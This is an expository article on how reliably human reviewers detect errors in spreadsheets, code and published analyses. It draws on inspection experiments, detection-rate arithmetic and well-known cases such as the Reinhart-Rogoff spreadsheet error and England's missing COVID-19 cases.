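# How often reviewers catch errors in human data analyses, and whether AI analyses are checked as well

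## What it means to catch an error, and how it is measured

Review of a data analysis is any organised attempt to find the mistakes in it. Programmers read one another's code, firms inspect the spreadsheets behind their budgets, journals send manuscripts to referees, and auditors examine company accounts. Statisticians re-run published code, or two of them program the same analysis separately and compare the results. People in these fields count their successes differently, so their figures must be compared with care. AI systems now carry out data analyses too, and we need to define what counts as checking well before we can ask whether people check that work as well as they check each other's.

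### Errors and defensible choices

An error is a step or number in an analysis that its author would accept as wrong once shown it. For example, an analyst might total a column of daily sales that runs from row 2 to row 101, using a formula that stops at row 96 and so omits the last five days. The analyst would correct the formula once someone pointed this out, because nothing about the business would justify leaving those days out.

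Now suppose the same analyst drops three days on which sales were ten times the usual level, on the grounds that a few bulk orders say little about ordinary demand. A colleague keeps those days because bulk orders are part of the business. Their averages may differ a good deal, but neither will retract their own on seeing the other's work. Dropping the outliers is a defensible choice, meaning one on which competent analysts may differ without either being wrong. Such choices are very common. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who call them a "garden of forking paths", in which one set of decisions can produce a positive result and another, equally justifiable, can produce none. Analysts who work separately on the same dataset do reach quite different answers.

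An objection counts as a catch only if it identifies an error rather than a defensible choice. Dropping the days was defensible, so a reviewer who objects to it has not caught an error, though the objection may be useful, and a reviewer who accepts it has not missed one. A researcher who scores defensible choices as errors will make reviewers look worse than they are.

It is not always clear what counts as an error. *Development of a checklist to detect errors in meta-analyses in systematic reviews*, a plan for a study of statistical mistakes in medical reviews, uses Brown and colleagues' strict definition of errors as "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect". But the plan also covers statistical methods whose assumptions the data do not meet, provided a trained analyst should have known better, which it describes as partly a matter of judgement. The test of what an author "would accept"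 also requires judgement. Some authors will defend anything, so in practice a researcher has to decide on the author's behalf.

Researchers also have to agree on how to count errors, because one mistyped price can corrupt fifty other cells in a spreadsheet. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) count an error only in the cell where it occurs and ignore the cells it corrupts, which they call the "original sin" method. If the corrupted cells also counted, the same spreadsheet would have fifty-one errors, and a reviewer who spotted the mistyped price could be credited with finding either one of them or all of them.

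### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer or group of reviewers finds. A false alarm is something correct that a reviewer reports as an error. If a document contains ten errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of them real, the detection rate is 60% and there are two false alarms.

A reviewer's detection rate doesn't mean much without the false alarm rate, and vice versa. A reviewer who marks every line as suspect has a detection rate of 100% but also flags every correct line.

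Both numbers can also refer to whole analyses instead of single errors. If an analysis has five errors and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each, independently of the rest, the chance of missing all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. The reviewer will therefore almost certainly send the analysis back, but on average will find only three of the five errors. If the analyst fixes those three and nobody looks again, the analysis goes out with two errors, even though the review counts as a success when the measure is whole analyses.

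### Two kinds of evidence

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find. The direct way to know this is to run an experiment with planted errors, in which researchers insert known errors into a document, give it to reviewers and count how many of them each reviewer reports.

Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many errors remain in a real program, a technique that Aurigemma and Panko trace to Harlan Mills in 1972. One team member plants errors in the program, and another searches it for errors. If the second person finds 15 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 that nobody planted, the detection rate is 75%. The 30 are then presumably 75% of the real errors, so there would be 40 real errors in total, with 10 still to be found.

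This calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and Aurigemma and Panko collect reasons to doubt that they are. People who plant errors overlook some kinds that occur naturally and tend to choose faults that are simple to define. They are also trying to make deliberately the mistakes that programmers make without noticing. According to the work Aurigemma and Panko review, the method has given good estimates of the easy errors left in a program but poor estimates of the hard ones.

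Researchers can make the errors less artificial. Aurigemma and Panko had people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a single right answer, then gave the results, with any natural errors, to other people to inspect. Researchers can also plant errors that people made in real work. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues took four software requirements documents and put back the 15 to 29 defects that each had contained during its development. The setting is still artificial, because the reviewers know they are in a study, have no deadline of their own and don't risk offending a colleague.

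The other kind of evidence comes from real analyses that have already been through review, such as published papers or spreadsheets in use. Researchers count the surviving errors, meaning those still present after review. The errors were not planted, and the stakes were real. But these counts do not give the detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors there were before review.

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, an analysis that starts with five will have two left on average. If another reviewer catches 30%, an analysis that starts with one will have 0.7 left on average. Someone who saw only the finished work would conclude that the second review was better, but its reviewer was half as good and left fewer errors only because there were fewer to begin with. The detection rate also can't be worked out from the number of errors left, since two would be expected to remain from five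 errors at 60%, four at 50% or twenty at 90%.

Counting only the errors a reviewer finds cannot show what share of the errors they catch. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe this problem in quality control. If items contain λ defects on average and one inspector detects each with probability p, the inspector's counts average λp, and no number of these counts can separate λ from p. A reviewer who reports twelve errors per analysis may be finding 60% of twenty or 30% of forty.

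The people who count surviving errors also miss some. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) points out that inspections of spreadsheets in everyday use report only the errors that inspectors found, so the true error rates are probably higher.

With a second reviewer, it is possible to estimate the total number of errors without planting any. In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya considered two proofreaders who read the same text separately, a problem that Klazar (2025) takes up in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Say the first finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists. If the two work independently, the first should find the same share of the second's errors, *c*/*b*, as of all errors, so the total is about *ab*/*c*. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both missed as (*a*−*c*)(*b*−*c*)/*c*. With lists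 of 12 and 10 errors and 6 in common, the estimate is 20 errors in total, of which the two found 16 and missed 4. The estimated detection rates are then 60% for the first proofreader and 50% for the second. Ecologists estimate animal numbers in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two reviewers work independently. Panko also notes that none of the inspections of working spreadsheets he reviewed had several people inspect separately and report their own lists, so the method could not be used there.

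### The chance that work which passed review is still wrong

Someone who receives a reviewed analysis has a more practical question than the reviewer's detection rate: given that it passed, how likely is it to be wrong? Let e be the share of analyses that contain an error before review. Let d be the detection rate, here the chance that review flags an analysis with an error in it, and f the false alarm rate, the chance that review flags an analysis with none. Of all the analyses, a share e(1−d) contains an error and passes anyway. A share (1−e)(1−f) is sound and passes. Nothing else passes, so the proportion of passed work that is wrong is

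e(1−d) / [e(1−d) + (1−e)(1−f)]

Reviewers with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 flag 60% of the analyses that contain an error and 10% of the sound ones. If a quarter of 1,000 analyses contain an error, the reviewers flag 150 of those 250 and pass 100. They also flag 75 of the 750 sound analyses and pass 675. So 100 of the 775 analyses that pass are wrong, about 13%. If only 5% of the 1,000 contain an error, the same reviewers pass 20 of the 50 wrong analyses and 855 of the 950 sound ones, so 20 of the 875 that pass are wrong, about 2%.

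Doctors meet the same arithmetic when a test comes back clear. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, call the chance that a clear result is correct the negative predictive value, and the formula above is one minus that value. In their example of liver scans, where three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers, 54 of the 81 normal scans were correct. Had only a quarter of the patients been ill, the same scan would have been right about 95% of the time when it came back normal. (The text on the journal's website gives 54/81 as 0.59. It is 0.67, and no school of statistics holds otherwise, which makes the figure a fair specimen of an error in the sense used here.)

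How much the starting point matters is plain when the detection rate varies as well. With f held at 0.1, the share of passed work that is wrong comes to:

| Share with an error before review (e) | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 21% | 13% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 10% |

A low error rate in finished work may be due to good reviewers or to good analysts, and the finished work alone does not show which. A reviewer who catches 30% of the bad analyses in a fairly clean set leaves about as many uncaught as one who catches 90% in a set of the same size with five times as many bad analyses.

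False alarms have little effect on these figures. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.3 in the 25% case moves the result from 13% to 16%. But false alarms do burden the people who have to deal with the flags. In the 5% case, reviewers flag 30 wrong analyses and 95 sound ones, so about three in four flags are false, and analysts who learn this may stop taking flags seriously.

The table also holds d and f fixed as e changes, but people may not work that way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools experiments on visual search, the kind of task that airport screeners and radiologists do. When targets become rare, people more readily answer that none is present, so they miss a larger share of the targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Visual search differs from reading code, and the size of any such effect in data review is unknown. Still, the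 finding is a reason for caution in applying a detection rate from an experiment in which every document contains errors to work in which few do. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the 5% case, the share of passed work that is wrong would rise from 2.3% to 3.4%.

### What a second and third reviewer add

If one reviewer has a probability p of finding an error, the probability of missing it is 1−p. If n reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is (1−p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability that at least one finds it is

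1 − (1−p)^n

At p = 0.6 this gives 84% for two reviewers and 94% for three. At p = 0.3, three reviewers reach 66%.

The p in this formula has to be a detection rate, but other rates are easily mistaken for one. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper on working with AI tools, reports that 110 of 200 results were acceptable at the first pass. It treats that share, 0.55, as one tool's detection probability and calculates about 80% for two. But an acceptance rate depends on the quality of the work as well as on how well it was checked, so neither figure measures detection alone.

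Even with the right p, real teams of reviewers find fewer errors than the formula predicts. In one spreadsheet experiment that Panko cites, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%, compared with the formula's 95% for a team of three.

Much of the reason is that some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose any reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the easy errors, which make up half the total, and a 30% chance of finding each of the hard ones. The average is still 60%, as before. Two reviewers will find 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, instead of the 84% the formula gives. Three will find 83% instead of 94%. Most of the errors the second reviewer finds are ones the first has already found. For two equally able reviewers, the shortfall is exactly the variance of p across the errors (here 0.09), so the formula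 holds only when every error is equally hard to find.

In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned that a model with one fixed detection probability can be extremely misleading for this reason. In one worked case with an average detection probability of 0.9, the expected number of errors remaining was 22 times what the fixed-probability model gave.

Pólya's estimate has the same problem. Suppose two reviewers read an analysis with ten easy errors and ten hard ones. On average, each finds 12 errors, and 9 of these are the same. The estimated total is then 12 × 12 / 9, or 16 errors, and together the reviewers have found 15. They would conclude that they had missed one error, when they had actually missed five, nearly all of them hard.

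Reviewers can also make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Two people who work from the same faulty instructions will both accept a result that follows those instructions. A second reviewer who has seen the first one's notes may look where the first one looked. A shared mistake is the same error made or missed by two people or systems that were meant to check each other. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot will not remove shared mistakes.

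Two reviewers with different strengths can find more errors than the formula predicts. If one finds 90% of the coding errors and 30% of the errors in statistical reasoning, and the other finds 30% and 90%, each alone finds 60% of an even mixture. Together they miss only 7% of each kind (0.1 × 0.7), so they find 93%. Two independent reviewers who each find 60% of both kinds would find 84%. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) works out the general case for software. Repeating the same fault-finding procedure does not give independent chances of success, but combining different procedures can find more faults than independence would predict.

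## Experiments with errors planted in code and spreadsheets

Michael Fagan developed code inspection at IBM in the 1970s as a formal way for programmers to check each other's work for mistakes. A small team reads a program line by line without running it. Researchers who study spreadsheet errors have borrowed the method because a spreadsheet is also a program, with formulas in cells instead of lines of code.

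### How a code inspection works

An inspection team usually has three to eight members, including a moderator who runs the process. They first meet to go through the program, so that everyone understands what each part should do. Then each inspector reads it alone and notes suspected errors. Fagan meant this stage mainly as preparation, but inspectors came to do most of their searching during it. Panko, whose 2016 overview describes the procedure, recommends reading for about an hour, at no more than about 100 lines of code an hour, because people who read for longer or faster find fewer errors.

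The inspectors then meet again. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes a version of this meeting in which one inspector paraphrases the code a few lines at a time, while the others raise problems they noted earlier or spot new ones. The team decides which problems are real, and the program's author logs these with their page and line numbers. After the meeting, the author fixes the logged problems.

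### What people find in spreadsheets

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had sixty undergraduates studying information systems inspect it, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. The students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups, and they were overconfident about their individual inspections. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group failed to report an error that a member had already found.

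The individual figure is typical. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, cite a pooled detection rate of 63% from eight experiments with 982 participants. Panko's 2016 overview gives an average of 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants.

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two errors. Participants found about 55% of the errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous. The accountants did better on accounting errors. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas.

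In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues asked 113 MBA students to search a one-page spreadsheet for eight errors, either on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. The students found about 50% of the errors overall. Those using paper found more than those using a screen, but took longer. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference, which is odd because a wrong formula is easiest to recognise by reading it. This suggests that many students were judging whether the numbers looked plausible. A fifth group, given a printout with each formula in small type under its result, found no more errors but seemed to raise fewer false alarms.

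All these researchers planted the errors, but in Aurigemma and Panko's 2014 comparison the inspectors searched for errors that people had made by accident, and the results were in line with the earlier experiments. (Two commercial error-checking programs did very poorly on the same errors.)

The detection rate, which averages about 60%, also varies widely between errors. In a 2004 experiment that Panko describes, Anderson had experienced spreadsheet developers look for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and half of the 14 were each found by fewer than 40%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors.

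### Why three readers find less than the formula predicts

Panko's groups found 83% of the errors, while the formula for independent reviewers gives 95%. The error that one group lost explains almost none of this gap, since it was one of 160 (eight for each of twenty groups).

Most of the gap probably exists because some errors are harder to find than others. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that inspectors found close to 90% only of typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, and did far worse on faulty logic, omissions and slips in long formulas. To take invented numbers, if each student had an 80% chance of finding each of six errors and a 12% chance of finding each of the other two, individuals would average 63%, as they did, and groups of three would find 82%, close to what Panko observed. A couple of hard errors are therefore enough to produce the gap.

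In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a workbook and asked 34 accounting and finance students to correct it alone. The students corrected 58% of the errors. Bishop and McDaid then pooled the results for every possible group of three students and found that the groups would have corrected 81% on average. The formula gives 93%. Meetings can't explain the shortfall because the students never met, and differences in ability can't explain it because the average covers every possible group. The remaining explanation is that some errors were harder to correct than others.

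Some errors were hard to find only because the students weren't looking for them. They corrected 11% of the spelling mistakes and other clerical errors, compared with 63% to 65% of each of the other types of error. Howe and Simkin had used a nearly identical workbook in 2006 but told their students that it might contain clerical errors. Those students found 66% of them.

The pattern is similar in program code. In a 1997 experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, which Panko (2007) describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, individuals found 23% of the planted errors, teams of three found 44%, and the best team found 63%.

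| Experiment | One person | Three people | Three people, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students, spreadsheet | 58% | 81% (pooled by calculation) | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

In each case, the share of errors that three people found was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than the formula predicts. Three people still found far more errors than one person did, and Panko's groups improved most on the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

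### Program code, team size and meetings

Panko puts the rate at which single inspectors find errors in program code at 20% to 40%, and the rate for teams in industry at 60% to 80%. A common summary of the early code experiments, from the 1970s and 1980s, is that people find about half of the errors, which is too high for one person reading alone. The experiments used different programs and different errors, so they don't establish that code is inherently harder to check than a spreadsheet.

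Between June 1994 and December 1995, Porter and colleagues followed 88 inspections of a compiler that developers at Lucent Technologies were writing, with more than 55,000 lines of new code. They chose at random whether one, two or four reviewers would read each piece of code, and drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They planted no errors, so they could not calculate what share of the errors reviewers caught. But because they assigned team sizes at random, the number of errors found per thousand lines can be compared fairly between teams of different sizes.

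Single reviewers found fewer errors than pairs, and the researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections. Teams of four, the company's usual size, found no more errors than pairs did. With only 26 single-session inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four, the researchers could have missed a small advantage for the larger teams. But the formula predicts a large advantage. If each reviewer found 40% of the errors, two would find 64% and four would find 87%.

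The extra reviewers do not seem to have been finding the same errors as the others. In at least half of the inspections, no two reviewers listed the same error. Porter and colleagues instead suspect the meetings, where teams of four rejected more of their members' reports as not real errors. Some of those reports may have been right.

The lack of overlap also suggests that each reviewer found well under 60% of the errors. If two people each find 60% independently, both will have found, on average, 43% of the errors on their combined list. This evidence is weak because the teams typically found three or four errors in a piece of code, so there would often be no overlap by chance.

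About half of the problems that reviewers at Lucent noted while reading alone were false alarms. Only 13% were errors that affected how the program worked, and most of the rest concerned style or ease of maintenance. Developers had to sort through nearly eight reports for each error that affected the program. Laboratory studies often report only the detection rate, which doesn't reflect this work.

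Researchers disagree about how many more errors reviewers find by meeting. Panko's groups found no new errors in their meetings, while reviewers at Lucent first identified 30% of the errors at the meeting. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, found only 5% for professional developers. Their 18 professionals and 48 graduate students worked in teams of three to review requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The two documents contained 42 and 26 known errors, all naturally occurring.

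Much of the difference between 5% and 30% comes from the denominators. Porter and Votta divided the errors first found at meetings by all the known errors in the document, whereas the Lucent figure is a share of the errors found. The professional teams found about 27% of the known errors, so 5% of all known errors is nearly a fifth of what they reported. Porter and Votta also counted errors that individuals had found but the team left out of its report. For the professionals, these losses were 6.7% of all known errors, so on balance their meetings did not increase the number of errors reported. The Lucent study left out such losses on the assumption that they were small.

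The reviewers' instructions on what to look for made more difference. Porter and Votta gave some teams a checklist and others only a general list of error types, and the checklist did not help. In other teams, each member followed a set procedure for finding one kind of error, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. Professional teams using these procedures found 38% of the errors and student teams found 51%, compared with 21% and 35% for teams using the other methods. This fits the earlier point that reviewers gain most from each other when their strengths differ.

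### Students and professionals

Many of the people in these experiments were students, but Bishop and McDaid also gave their workbook to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, who corrected 72% of the errors against the students' 58%. The professionals were also quicker, taking 28 minutes on average against 36. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, report that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The professionals were clearly better at correcting formula errors (79% against 63%) and breaches of company rules (85% against 65%), but not data entry errors. However, they worked in their own time with no limit, while the students had a one-hour class.

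The professionals did worse than the students on one formula, which gave a warning when costs passed 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet set the limit at 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't look closely at the number.

These figures count corrections, so they understate how often people noticed something wrong. In another formula, which referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet, 38% of the professionals corrected the error and another 46% noticed it but corrected it wrongly. Both groups would have succeeded as reviewers who only had to flag the cell.

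In Porter and Votta's experiment, the professionals found fewer errors than the students with every method. The comparisons between methods were almost the same for both groups, so Porter and Votta conclude that students can be an adequate stand-in for professionals. Together with the results for the accountants in Galletta's 1993 experiment and Anderson's experienced developers, these results suggest that professional experience helps with some errors, but they give no reason to think that professionals find nearly every error.

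A more serious worry is that the experiments differ from real work. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* that spreadsheets in use are usually larger and more complex than those in experiments, and that the people who build them are likely to be more experienced and motivated. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* calls the relevance of laboratory results to real work "questionable".

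The laboratory figures seem more likely to overstate than understate how well everyday checking works. Participants in an experiment have a small spreadsheet and only have to look for errors. At work, according to Panko, detailed inspection of spreadsheets is rare, and it is usually done by one person going quickly through a lot of material. He cites a survey of two organisations whose spreadsheets averaged over 4,000 formulas. At 100 formulas an hour, reading one would take 40 hours, though copied formulas would shorten the job.

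People also skip cells when they check spreadsheets. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells their participants selected, and found that they tended to check the first formula in a copied row or column and pay less attention to the rest. Participants who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and the number of cells accounted for about 62% of the variation in their scores. Part of that link is automatic, because Bishop and McDaid counted every edited cell as inspected.

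### How many errors there are to find

The number of errors that get past reviewers also depends on how many errors were made in the first place. Panko pools 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each building spreadsheets alone, made errors in 3.9% of cells. For program code, he cites four large collections of industry inspections, published between 1986 and 2006, in which inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. The true rates for code must be higher, because these figures leave out the errors that inspectors missed. The spreadsheet problems had known answers, so the researchers could count every error.

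An error rate of 3.9% per cell can make a final result unreliable, because the result may depend on a long chain of cells. If it depends on 100 cells and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.961^100, or 98%. If one person then inspects the spreadsheet, finds 60% of the errors and corrects them properly, the chance that an error remains is 79%. If a team finds and corrects 83%, the chance is 49%. Software companies get much lower error rates by testing repeatedly. Panko cites final rates of 0.1% to 0.3% of lines.

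Auditors who examine spreadsheets in use find errors in most of them, although the proportion depends on which errors they count. Panko's 2000 survey covers seven audits of 367 spreadsheets, in which auditors found errors in 24%. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from a single 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. In the audits from 1997 onwards, auditors found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko count nine studies since 1995, with errors found in 84% of 163 spreadsheets.

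Bishop and McDaid cite a 2007 study by Powell, Baker and Lawson that found errors in 94% of 50 spreadsheets. That figure may be too high under this report's definition of error, because the same team's auditing protocol counts any number typed directly into a formula as an error. Other researchers treat that as poor design, since the result may be correct.

In other respects the audits understate the problem. Auditors miss errors, like other reviewers, and some report only the serious ones. Powell and colleagues designed their protocol for auditors who have no access to the spreadsheet's developer. Such an auditor can see that a total leaves out a row, but will struggle to notice that the developer forgot a cost. In one experiment that Panko describes, omissions like this accounted for 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet.

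Auditors who spend longer also tend to find more errors. In Panko's comparison, inspections that took about a week of one person's time found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson spent an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and found errors in 0.9% of cells, not counting numbers typed into formulas. An audit that used only software found errors in 0.4%. The audits covered different spreadsheets, so time may not fully explain the differences. If the week-long inspections caught 60% of the errors, as people do in the laboratory, the true rates in those spreadsheets would be 2.0% to 4.2%, close to the rate at which people make errors when they build spreadsheets in experiments.

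## Well-known spreadsheet errors that passed review

Investigators and other researchers have traced a few spreadsheet errors closely enough to show how they got past review and how much damage they did, which audit counts don't show. The best-known errors affected a paper on government debt, a bank's risk model, England's count of COVID-19 cases and gene names.

### Government debt and growth

In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped years of data from 20 advanced economies by government debt as a share of GDP. They reported that between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when it was above. Politicians who favoured spending cuts often cited the paper. A 2013 budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed used it as the only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

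Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce the results. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online, but had not specified the exact series, years and methods they used. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of Herndon's professors, Robert Pollin, first assumed that a student contradicting eminent economists had "got to be wrong", and took about a month to change his mind. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Herndon, Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash posted a critique 11 days later, about three years after the paper came out.

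Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) explain the spreadsheet error in the journal version, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* The 20 countries occupied rows 30 to 49, but the formulas for average growth covered only rows 30 to 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff made the same mistake in a second set of calculations, which went back to 1790.

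Of the omitted countries, only Belgium would have changed the average for the high-debt group after 1946. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90% of GDP in that period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already chosen to leave out the only years in which Australia's and Canada's debts were that high. Growth in the seven remaining countries averaged almost exactly zero. Including Belgium, at 2.6%, would have raised the average to 0.3%.

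Two deliberate decisions had more effect. Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when those economies mostly grew quickly, but kept them for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four years. They also averaged by country, so each country counted equally no matter how many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand was left with one year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19 years, when growth averaged 2.4%.

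Herndon and colleagues recalculated growth in the high-debt group with each of these steps alone and in combination:

| Steps applied to the full data | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (every year of every country counts equally) | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Averaging by country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and averaging by country | 0.3% |
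| Both of these and the formula error | 0.0% |
| All of these and a copying error | −0.1% |

The copying error put New Zealand's figure into the summary sheet as −7.9% instead of −7.6%. This lowered the average by only about 0.04 percentage points, but that was enough to change the rounded average from 0.0% to −0.1%.

The table shows that a reviewer who found only the Excel error would have raised average growth by 0.3 points. Growth would still have been 2.7 points lower than in the group with debts of 60% to 90%, so the paper's main claim would have looked much the same. The World Economic Forum's guide incorrectly attributes the −0.1% to the Excel error.

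Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong, so it was an error in the strict sense. The averaging by country was closer to a defensible choice. Herndon and colleagues call it arbitrary but concede that 19 successive years in one country may not provide 19 times as much information as one year. The exclusions are harder to classify. Reinhart and Rogoff did not disclose them in the paper, and they restored the missing years in their May 2013 corrections.

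Reinhart and Rogoff kept their method of averaging. They also said they had always put more weight on the median, which is less sensitive to extreme years. But the formula error and the exclusions had affected the median too. In their own corrected figures, median growth in the high-debt group rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, compared with 2.9% in the next-lower debt group. In their first reply, quoted in the New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff*, they stressed that they had written of an association between debt and growth, not of causality.

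The case is weak evidence of how well journal referees catch errors. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*'s annual issue of papers from the American Economic Association's conference, and those papers did not ordinarily go through the journal's full refereeing. Ordinary referees might also have missed the formula error, because they would have had the manuscript to read, and Herndon could not find the error until he had the working spreadsheet.

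### JPMorgan's risk model

In early 2012, JPMorgan introduced a new model to estimate value at risk for its Chief Investment Office. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in normal market conditions. The model went through a formal review. That year, the office made large losses on a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers are likely to repay.

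A spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half what it should have been. According to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an online account that cites the bank's task force report, this halved the model's input for volatility, which is how much prices move.

The same account describes the new model as formally approved. The reviewers had considered whether its method was defensible. Dividing by an average may well have been defensible, but the spreadsheet did a different calculation. A reviewer can assess a written method thoroughly and still miss this kind of error, which shows up only when someone reads the formula or recalculates its result. The office whose risk the model measured had also proposed the change, so the people closest to the spreadsheet had little reason to question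 a low number.

The bank first reported the office's value at risk for the first quarter of 2012 as $67 million. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank later restated the figure as $129 million using the old model. The first figure is about half the second, as it would be if halving the volatility had also halved the result. But the bank had replaced the whole model, so other differences between the old and new models could also have contributed.

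The formula was in use for a few months at most. In May 2012 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank had judged the new model inadequate and gone back to the old one, according to Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle*. The public learned of the formula later, from the report of the management task force that investigated the losses. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors dated 16 January, announced the report's release. A board committee with its own lawyers and expert adviser had carried out a separate review and agreed with the report's substance.

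The faulty formula made the positions look safer than they were, but it didn't directly cause the loss. It is not clear how much of the loss a correct formula would have prevented. According to Forensic Legibility, people also disputed whether the error was an accident.

### COVID-19 cases missing in England

In autumn 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily case counts. The agency also passed cases on to contact tracers, who warned people who might have caught the disease. According to a Guardian report quoted in FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020), one laboratory sent its results as a CSV file, a plain list of values separated by commas, which can be any length. The agency loaded the file into Excel and added the results to its main database. But an Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,576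 rows, or 65,536 in older versions, and Excel cuts off any rows beyond that.

The older format's row limit is the more likely cause. MobyGeek's *16,000 COVID-19 Cases Were Missing Because The UK Used Microsoft Excel* reports that the agency used the older format and that a file had room for about 1,400 cases, which implies more than 45 rows per case. At that rate, a file in the newer format would have held over 20,000 cases, well above the nearly 7,000 a day that the whole country was reporting.

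Public Health England found the problem itself, overnight on 2 October, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. The missing cases dated from 25 September to 2 October, so the error had lasted about eight days. The agency had sent all the outstanding cases to contact tracers by 1am on 3 October (Digital Health, 2020). It then added them to the totals for 3 and 4 October, inflating both days' counts.

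Fetzer and Graeber (2020), who used the episode in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* to study the effects of late tracing, put the missing tests at 15% to 20% of all cases in England over the period. The share was far higher in some regions. The BBC calculated that the North West's count for the week to 1 October rose by 92.6% after the agency added the missing tests, although a few of the additional cases were results that had come in late.

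This was a failure of routine checking more than of review, since a daily count has no referees. The kind of inspection people do in spreadsheet experiments would also have missed the error, because all 65,536 rows left in the file were correct. To catch it, a checker had to compare the file with something outside it, such as the number of results the laboratory had sent.

### Gene names turned into dates

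Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date. If a biologist enters SEPT2, the symbol for the gene septin 2, Excel changes it to 2-Sep, and it changes MARCH1 to 1-Mar. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so reformatting the cell as text produces that count instead of restoring the name. MARCH1 entered in 2016 would become 42430. Excel also interprets some laboratory codes as very large numbers, changing 2310009E13 to 2.31E+19.

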